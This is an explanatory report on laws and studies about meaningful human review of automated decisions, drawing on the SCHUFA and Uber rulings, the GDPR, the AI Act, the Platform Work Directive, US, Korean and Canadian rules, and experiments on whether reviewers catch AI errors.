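SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates credit scores, which estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

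The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

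The judges reached this conclusion by first reading "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness. They then noted that nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. Finally, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, regardless of who signs the refusal.

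The CJEU was also worried about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe her an explanation but couldn't give one, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The ruling makes it harder for a company to escape Article 22 by having a person act on the score. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, pointed out that the CJEU accepted the German court's description of how heavily lenders relied on the score. A lender that approves many applicants with low scores, or refuses many with high ones, could argue that its case is different. The CJEU also didn't examine what any bank employee had done, so the judgment sets no standard for a good review.

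It is less clear how far the ruling helps the supermarket's applicants. The circumvention argument concerned three parties, where one company produced the score and another acted on it. The chain probably controls how the CV tool is used and can demand information from the software company, so the gap that troubled the judges would be smaller. The reasoning about influence applies better, because if a low CV score leads to rejection in almost all cases, it is hard to see why the manager's signature should matter more than the bank's.

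### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Amsterdam's courts have examined Uber's review process in a case where the company had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software had flagged the drivers using dozens of rules and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, these employees had to look at other facts and circumstances before confirming fraud.

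The Amsterdam District Court found meaningful human intervention in 2021. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that a specialised team's investigation, followed by a unanimous decision by two employees, was enough for the judges. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers.

The appeal judges wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference. Uber said its team in Kraków investigated every case by hand, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the company did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after an initial block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. It also had no evidence that Uber had heard the three drivers. The fourth driver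 lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

Uber's formal process was stricter than most employers' because two reviewers had to agree. Uber said they also took part in practice, but it lost because it couldn't prove what they contributed. The ruling is useful as a warning, though it doesn't establish how much review would have been enough. An interview is good evidence that a person influenced a decision, but Article 22 doesn't require one.

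The finding mattered because the court confined the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, as Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on this and two related rulings about Uber and the ride company Ola. The three drivers could demand an explanation, and Uber could not refuse outright by citing trade secrets. Someone whose case a person had properly reviewed had no such right, even if an algorithm had played a crucial part. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 upheld a request for an explanation although the decision was not fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act has since narrowed this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, whether or not a person reviewed the decision.

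In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with an order to give two drivers the information, according to the drivers' union ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case that began with a complaint brought by a French human rights group in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation covered 2018 to 2022, when Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivate them if their ratings stayed low. Uber said it would appeal.

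### How the UK, California and the Dutch regulator define involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

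The UK also now generally allows companies to make solely automated decisions, though strict limits remain on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. If a token reviewer counted as human involvement, people in the UK would usually lose these safeguards, whereas in the EU an otherwise prohibited decision might become lawful.

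California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. An earlier draft had also covered technology that substantially facilitated a person's decision, which would have caught many more tools. Under the final text, human involvement takes a tool outside the rules only if the reviewer does or has all of the following:

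- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This list is close to the European guidelines but easier to apply, because a business can check each item against a job description and a case file. It leaves out time and workload. A business might also satisfy the first and last items with training and a written policy, so only the middle item would distinguish a real reviewer from a nominal one.

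Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document that the Dutch authority published in March, discusses working conditions in far more detail. It is guidance and sets no pass mark. Its questions for organisations cover four areas: the reviewers, the technology, the process and the governance around it. A final version followed in July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

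The supermarket chain would have poor answers to several of the authority's questions, including how many cases a reviewer assesses in a day, whether there is a minimum, how often reviewers go against the algorithm, and what happens to them when they do. The authority sets no ideal time per decision, because that depends on the context, but it considers review less meaningful when the reviewer has less time. It also warns that reviewers may have the formal power to overrule an algorithm without being able to use it in practice. At the Polish public employment service, a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change, and they rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes.

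The document emphasises information that the algorithm lacks. In one example, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had a dental appointment. The authority says the decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider such facts. It also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt the algorithm's results uncritically.

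### Exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act has a version of the same mechanism in Article 6(3). A system intended for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers systems that only:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
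- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- prepare for an assessment.

A program that converts 600 CVs into a common format would probably qualify for the exemption. The ranking tool would not, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A deployer can't make a system qualify just by having a manager approve its output, because the exemption depends mainly on the task the provider designed the system for.

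The exemption's weakness is that providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they must document their reasoning and register the exempted system in an EU database. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission's Omnibus proposal would have dropped the registration requirement. It says the EU's data protection authorities objected because this would undermine accountability and public trust. The Council's negotiating position restored the requirement. Without a register, outsiders would have had little chance of finding a provider that had wrongly described its ranking software as preparatory.

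Article 50(4) contains a simpler exemption. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The article doesn't say that the review must be meaningful. An editor who skims an AI-written report on a council meeting and puts it on a newspaper's website arguably satisfies the wording. Readers can still hold whoever has editorial responsibility answerable for mistakes, but readers may never learn that a machine wrote the text.

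### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

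An employer can therefore exempt itself from the law by concluding that its recruiters give the score no more weight than, say, the interview. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Those numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have used one in a way the rules don't cover. The researchers argued that nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart from a violation, because the employer decides privately whether the law applies and doesn't have to publish that decision. An employer whose audit found bias also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply.

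The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency responsible. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The sample was small, but the difference suggests that the agency had been treating employers' silence as a sign of compliance.

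### Humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" much as polluters use green labels, reassuring the public without disclosing what the person does. They also see a legal motive, because where a law exempts systems with a human in the loop, a company has an incentive to say that its system has one and to say no more. Levitina has a similar worry about "compliance washing", in which an organisation formally satisfies the data protection rules without protecting anyone.

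The Dutch authority's document quotes a study by Ben Wagner that gives the charge some support. Wagner looked at moderators who reviewed content flagged by an algorithm on a large social network. They were badly paid and typically had a few seconds for each item. He concluded that they seemed to be employed partly to suggest human agency where very little existed.

Wilson and colleagues overstate the legal consequences when they suggest that people lose all protection under the GDPR once a human is involved. The regulation's general principles and the right of access to one's own data also apply to partly automated decisions. Their paper is a conceptual argument and contains no estimate of how many companies use nominal reviewers to avoid a rule.

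A defender of the existing law can reply that courts look at a person's actual influence on a decision. In the SCHUFA case, the judges focused on the score that determined the bank's answer rather than on the bank's own role. In the Uber case, two reviewers and a written protocol did not persuade the court. The European guidelines had addressed token human involvement years earlier, and California's test would exclude a reviewer who analyses nothing.

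This is a good answer for cases that reach a court or a regulator, but the law is weaker at finding those who fail its test of involvement. OQ knew where the refusal came from, and Uber's drivers had a union behind them. A rejected job applicant usually has neither advantage. Levitina points out that a company that considers its decisions reviewed may tell people nothing about the automation, leaving them no practical way to discover that the review was empty. Even with strong backing, the French drivers waited six years from their complaint to the fine. Levitina proposes that companies always tell people about automation and explain how much of the decision a person made.

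### The manager with 200 rejections

In this example, the manager sees a name, a score and a short summary for each applicant. The manager may open the full CV and reverse any rejection, but reverses none during this hour.

| Rule | What would take the case outside it | Does the manager's hour do so? | What follows if the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A competent person with authority considers all relevant data and can change the result | Probably not | The rejections are unlawful unless an exception covers them |
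| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Meaningful human involvement, taking account of the role of profiling | Probably not | Applicants can respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention |
| California's rules | A person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | No, unless the manager analysed each case | The chain owes applicants notice and information, and in some cases a way to opt out |
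| New York City's Local Law 144 | The score carries no more weight than some other criterion and doesn't overrule other conclusions | No, if the score settled the outcome | The chain needs a yearly bias audit and must publish a summary |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The tool poses no significant risk and doesn't profile people | No, whatever the manager does | The high-risk duties apply |

The manager has the authority and may well have the competence required under the GDPR. But the manager must also consider all relevant data, and nobody can read a CV and compare it with a job description in 18 seconds. The chain could rely on the contract exception and argue that it had to automate. The European guidelines accept that argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but the chain has 600. Even if the argument succeeded, the chain would have to offer each rejected applicant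 a human review on request.

Small changes to the facts could reverse the result. If the manager had read all 200 CVs the day before and used the hour only to record decisions, the approvals would complete a real review. If the job legally required a licence and the tool had rejected people who didn't have one, 18 seconds might be enough to check each rejection. But a manager who spent ten minutes on each file with orders always to follow the ranking would have no real authority, so the time spent reading would not count.

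In a dispute, the chain would need the kind of evidence Uber lacked, such as past cases in which managers overruled the tool, their reasons, and any contact with applicants. A record of no reversals wouldn't prove rubber-stamping by itself, because the tool might have been right each time, but it would be hard to explain alongside the time stamps. Applicants would first have to suspect there was something to dispute. The notice that Article 26 of the AI Act will require could prompt that suspicion, and the chain will have to give it even if a manager reviews every rejection.

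## How do other laws and rules require human oversight?

The GDPR sometimes allows a company to make automated decisions without human review. Several other rules require a company or public body to involve a person. Some require a person to make the decision. Others let the system decide but require a person to monitor it, or let the affected person demand a human review afterwards. These designs differ mainly in how long a mistake lasts and who bears the consequences until it is corrected, and many laws combine them.

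### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website, such as food delivery services. It takes effect through national laws, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published draft legislation. Until a country passes its law, its couriers generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform, though they can still rely on the GDPR.

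South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, as Eichen notes in an article for IAPP. Its strictest oversight duties concern "high-impact" AI, which the law firm Shin & Kim describes as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in areas such as recruitment and loan screening. CSET's English translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists the assessment of schoolchildren.

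Canada and the United States have rules for their own governments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that federal institutions use to make an administrative decision or related assessment about a client. In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies' high-impact AI. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the deadline has passed.

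California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only clinicians to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary when a doctor has asked an insurer to pay for it.

Colorado has no such law in force yet. The state passed an AI Act in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, weeks before it would have taken effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Enforcement may start later than that, because a court has stayed it until 14 days after ruling on a motion by xAI, as the legal news site LawFuel reported in mid-2026. xAI will file that motion only after the state finishes its detailed rules.

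The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it, and it binds only those that ratify it. It requires governments to ensure oversight suited to the context and risks, but lets them decide how to design it. A person harmed by an AI system would usually have to rely on whatever national law a government passed to comply with the convention.

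The table compares the five sets of rules that already bind companies or public bodies somewhere.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | When a person must act | Competence and authority | Can the affected person demand review? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | Before any restriction, suspension or termination, and in an evaluation at least every two years | Overseers need competence, training and authority to override, and have protection from retaliation | Yes, with a written reply within two weeks | Compensation, and fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
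| Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that provide high-impact AI products or services | While the system runs, at points the business defines | Staff need training, and the business must name a responsible manager | Not under this Act | An order to correct the breach, then a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring it |
| Canada's directive | The senior official in charge of the programme | Before the final decision, if the system has a high impact level | Staff need training to review and explain decisions | Through the appeals that exist for that type of decision | Management measures within government |
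| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | During use, and when someone appeals | Agencies must train and assess operators | Yes, where appropriate | The agency must pause or stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |
| California's SB 1120 | Health plans and health insurers | Before a denial, delay or change of care based on medical necessity | A clinician needs a licence and competence in the clinical issue | Yes, through existing appeals and independent medical review | Penalties from the state regulator |

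### A person who must decide

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision. The preamble defines a restriction as any limit on the person's ability to work through the account, so even a short block on new orders needs a human decision. There is no exception for consent, contractual necessity or emergencies.

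A platform also can't avoid the directive's other safeguards by adding a human reviewer. The directive defines automated decision-making systems as those that "take or support" significant decisions, so workers keep their right to an explanation even when a person makes the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower because it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

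Article 10 is less clear about who may decide on suspensions. It requires the people who carry out "oversight and evaluation" to have competence, training and authority, but the paragraph on suspensions mentions only "a human being". A platform could argue that it needs only a small team of trained overseers and that any employee may approve suspensions. This reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, and a court that followed the Amsterdam judges in the Uber case would probably reject a purely symbolic approval. Still, legislators could have prevented the argument by extending the competence requirement to the person who decides.

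California's SB 1120 prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the specific clinical issue, may make that determination. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer therefore can't satisfy the law by assigning a batch of denials to an administrator, and a cardiologist may not be competent to judge a request for spinal surgery. The law is less clear about whether software may approve a request by itself, because the prohibition covers only denials, delays and changes, but the law also reserves determinations of medical necessity for clinicians.

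Canada requires a human to make the final decision only for high-impact decisions. A department first completes the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places the system on one of four levels, which range from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact and brief, reversible effects, to Level IV, for decisions with very high impact and irreversible effects. The system may decide by itself at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision.

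Whether a person must make the final decision depends on the boundary between Levels II and III, which is 50% of the maximum risk score. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points can deduct 15% from a system's risk score. If the score was 55%, the deduction would move the system from Level III to Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. The deduction rewards useful precautions, such as consulting outsiders and testing data for bias, but these can't replace an official who listens to an applicant with unusual circumstances.

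The directive's other requirements apply whether a person or a system decides. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. A Canadian department therefore can't avoid those requirements by adding a nominal reviewer.

### A person who must monitor

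Korea's Act lets the system act but requires that people be able to correct it, which is the role Baum and Laux compare to a switch. Cooley (2026), a law firm, lists human intervention and supervision among the duties for high-impact AI, along with records of safety measures and a plan to protect users. According to Baker Botts, another law firm, supervision requires the business to define when and how people can intervene, provide ways to interrupt the system and roll back its actions, and schedule inspections. The business must also train staff in the system's limitations and provide contact details for a responsible manager.

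An inspector could check several of these practical requirements by asking for a demonstration. But the business chooses where people intervene, and it could choose points where they rarely interrupt anything. The penalty is also small, and Korea's science ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

The duties may also not apply to the people best placed to notice errors. Shin & Kim's summary of the Korean Act uses "deployer" to mean someone who provides AI products or services based on another developer's AI, which differs from the EU's usage. A supermarket chain that bought a CV-screening tool and used it only for its own hiring might therefore have none of these duties, although its recruiters would see the rejected applications.

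The Platform Work Directive requires monitoring in addition to human decisions. Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated systems on working conditions and equal treatment at least every two years, and must involve workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a decision that breached someone's rights, they must take the necessary steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing or abandoning the system. An evaluation of all suspensions could show, for example, that the software suspends migrant couriers twice as often as others.

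Article 10 also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no equivalent. Such protection might have made staff at the Polish employment service more willing to go against their algorithm.

The US memorandum requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI after deployment and provide human oversight that matches the risks. Agencies must also ensure sufficient "training and assessment" of the people who operate the AI or use its output, according to a list of the memorandum's minimum practices published by Mondaq. An agency could meet the assessment requirement, which is unusual, by testing staff on the software manual or by giving them cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. Agencies must pause or stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, National Law Review reports. They can grant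 waivers but must publicly report them with a justification.

### A right to review afterwards

A right to review takes less work to provide because a person examines only contested decisions. Under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss it with a competent contact person. If the platform suspends a worker, it must also give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If the worker then asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply.

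The article doesn't require a different person to carry out the review, so the employee who approved a suspension could also confirm it. It also doesn't cover people who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms, which could exclude some self-employed workers. The rule that a human must make the original decision has no such exclusion.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act relies more heavily on informing people and reviewing decisions. It will apply when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions, so a business won't necessarily avoid the law by having a person sign off on them. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) reports that businesses will have to notify consumers beforehand and explain adverse outcomes within 30 days, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The 2024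 Act would also have required many organisations to run risk-management programmes. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that the state dropped much of that framework but kept human review.

Some evidence suggests that reviews correct many decisions. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing for Human Rights Watch, describe a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The workers reported these outcomes themselves, and those who answered may have had worse experiences than most. Even so, the result suggests that later review can restore accounts, though many of these workers lost access to their income first. A competent person reviewing the decisions beforehand might have prevented that loss.

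People also have to ask for a review, which takes time and confidence. Someone who works for three platforms may switch to another instead, and someone who reads the language poorly may not understand the notice. A low number of requests is therefore weak evidence that the system makes few mistakes.

### A courier's suspended account in Milan and Seoul

Suppose a courier in Milan takes three long detours on a Friday evening to avoid a closed road, and the delivery platform's software flags this because it looks like an attempt to inflate pay. In the case that led to Uber's Dutch fine, the company's systems temporarily suspended some drivers on similar grounds. The drivers were suspected of taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Uber said these suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently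 deactivated such accounts without human review.

If Italy's law follows the directive closely, the Milan platform's software may flag the account, but an employee must decide whether to suspend it. If that employee checks a map of road closures or phones the courier, the courier won't be suspended. If the employee approves the suspension, the courier receives written reasons and can request a review. A courier who earns €80 a day and would have worked ten days in the next two weeks could lose €800 before the reply to that request is due.

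If a suspension infringes the courier's rights, the platform must reverse it within two weeks of the original decision. The deadline for replying to the courier, however, runs from the courier's request, so a courier who asks on day 10 might not get an answer until day 24, ten days after the platform should have corrected the mistake. The courier could seek compensation for the lost income, with help from a union or another representative if necessary, and a court could order the platform to disclose its evidence.

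Suppose the same thing happens in Seoul, and the platform's system counts as high-impact AI. The software could block the account immediately. The platform would need trained staff who could interrupt the system and undo its actions, but the Act wouldn't require any of them to review this courier's case. The courier could contact the responsible manager and use the platform's complaints process. Korea's data protection law also gives people some rights to refuse fully automated decisions or have them explained.

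The Milan courier is better protected against an isolated mistake. The Korean design could work better if the closed road led to 200 wrongful suspensions in an hour, because a supervisor who noticed the cluster could halt the system and restore all the accounts together. In Milan, ten employees who each approved 20 suspensions might not realise that they were seeing the same error. The directive also requires monitoring, but an evaluation every two years would come too late for these couriers. The Seoul platform can also suspend a real fraudster immediately, while the Milan platform has to wait for an employee to approve the suspension.

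### Cost and delay

The cost of requiring a human decision grows with the number of decisions, however few of them are wrong. Suppose the software flags 1,000 accounts a week, 100 of them wrongly, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Three arrangements would then have quite different results:

- **An employee decides every case.** This takes about 167 hours a week, or the work of four full-time employees. If they recognise every error, nobody loses their account wrongly.
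- **The software suspends accounts and an employee reviews complaints.** If 150 people complain, including 40 of those wrongly suspended, the reviews take 25 hours. The other 60 stay suspended.
- **The software suspends accounts and an overseer checks a random sample of 100.** This takes about 17 hours and finds ten errors on average. It helps the other 90 people only if the overseer recognises a pattern and corrects its cause.

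The first arrangement looks much less attractive if the reviewers are careless. At the supermarket manager's 18 seconds per case, they would finish all 1,000 in five hours. The platform would save 162 hours and could still claim that a human had made every decision. To prevent this, the directive requires "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight, but it doesn't specify a number of staff or a minimum time per case.

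A human decision also causes delay. Because Article 10 has no exception for emergencies, a ride-hailing platform that receives a report of a violent driver at 3 a.m. needs somebody on duty who can suspend the account. Small platforms may struggle to afford a night shift. This is a reasonable objection to the rule as written, and an exception allowing a short automatic suspension followed by a prompt human decision would address it. The exception would need a strict time limit, since a platform could otherwise treat every suspicion of fraud as an emergency.

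Critics of these laws have mostly objected to their general burden. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), critics of Colorado's 2024 Act objected to its broad scope, its potential cost to businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. The law that replaced it retains human review, so the repeal is not good evidence that review itself was too expensive. Resources can still affect how well review works. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller US agencies, including some whose tools most affect people on low incomes, may struggle to provide the safeguards in the federal memorandum.

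*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, makes a different criticism, that the Korean Act burdens companies with "process-heavy reporting rather than performance-based oversight". ITIF wants lighter regulation, but its criticism should also concern people who want stricter rules, because a platform can complete its required reports and still miss wrongful suspensions.

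Lawmakers can reduce the work that mandatory human decisions create by requiring them only for harmful outcomes. Article 10 does this by letting software lift a suspension without a human decision. This saves the most work when the software makes few adverse recommendations. If it flags thousands of people a week, the platform has to hire more reviewers, give each case less time or improve the software so that it flags fewer people.

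## Do people catch AI errors in experiments, and what helps them?

A law can require a person to decide, monitor or review, but this reduces mistakes only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Whether they do depends on their detection rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that they correct, and their false override rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change.

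### The break-even point

Suppose the supermarket chain's CV tool sorts 1,000 applications into "shortlist" and "reject", and 50 of the results are wrong. A recruiter checks all 1,000, corrects 40% of the wrong results and wrongly changes 4% of the correct ones. The recruiter fixes 20 mistakes and misses 30, but adds 38 new ones (4% of the 950 correct results), so the chain ends up with 68 mistakes instead of 50.

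If p is the system's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false override rate, the final error rate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The left-hand term covers the errors that the overseer misses, and the right-hand term covers those that the overseer adds. Oversight reduces errors only if the total is smaller than p. That condition simplifies to pd > (1 − p)f, or

d / f > (1 − p) / p

| System's error rate (p) | How many times larger than f must d be? | Highest tolerable f if the overseer catches 40% of errors |
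|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

The more accurate the system, the more selective its overseer has to be about overriding it. If the recruiter wrongly overrode 4% of the CV tool's correct decisions, they would need to catch more than 76% of its errors to reduce mistakes overall. If the tool's error rate fell below about 3.8%, even a recruiter who caught every error would add more mistakes than they removed at the same override rate. These figures illustrate Bainbridge's worry about people who monitor machines that outperform them.

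The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. If the recruiter rescues 20 good applicants and adds 38 weak ones to the shortlist, the chain loses some interview time and 20 people get a fair chance. The recruiter's review is still worthwhile if the average mistake it corrects does at least 1.9 times as much harm as the average mistake it adds. The formula also ignores the other purposes of oversight, such as making somebody answerable. But an experiment that reports only how many errors people caught can't show whether their involvement reduced errors overall.

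### Fair and discriminatory AI in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested a situation close to the one Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to cover. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants, with or without advice from an AI.

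To find out how good the applicants really were, the researchers first had 528 members of the public in the two countries complete two tasks. In the first, which stood in for doing a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the second, which stood in for repaying a loan, they received borrowed money, saw it triple in value and decided how much to give back. The researchers then trained models to predict performance on each task. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced measured accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%.

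In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one applicant from each pair. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. Those with AI saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and told those with AI which kind they had. They also warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so they could act on the warning without having to detect the bias themselves.

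Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

The AI still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against both women and Italians. One possible reason for the difference is that the professionals could still see an applicant's nationality on the screen even when the model left it out. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and these personal preferences affected choices to the same extent in all three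 groups.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This describes their overall behaviour well, but it shouldn't reassure a rejected applicant, because the professionals' scepticism kept them from benefiting from the AI's accuracy and didn't cancel out its discrimination.

Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for interviews and group workshops, in which they thought aloud while repeating parts of the task. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, even when they thought these were unfair. They were happy for AI to process data, less happy for it to guide decisions, and least happy for it to judge "soft" qualities. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right and that they had too little guidance on when to override the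 AI. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but their answers suggest that the warning had so little effect because recruiters who learn that a tool discriminates still don't know whether their employer wants them to disregard it.

The researchers also held workshops with 14 specialists in fair AI and eight Commission policymakers, who stressed the need to measure real outcomes, not just compliance with rules. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

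### Selective trust in an algorithm's score

People may also accept an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands (*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

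Most participants believed the written evaluation rather than the score. Among 605 citizens in February 2020, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did when it came from consultants. Among 904 citizens a month later, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

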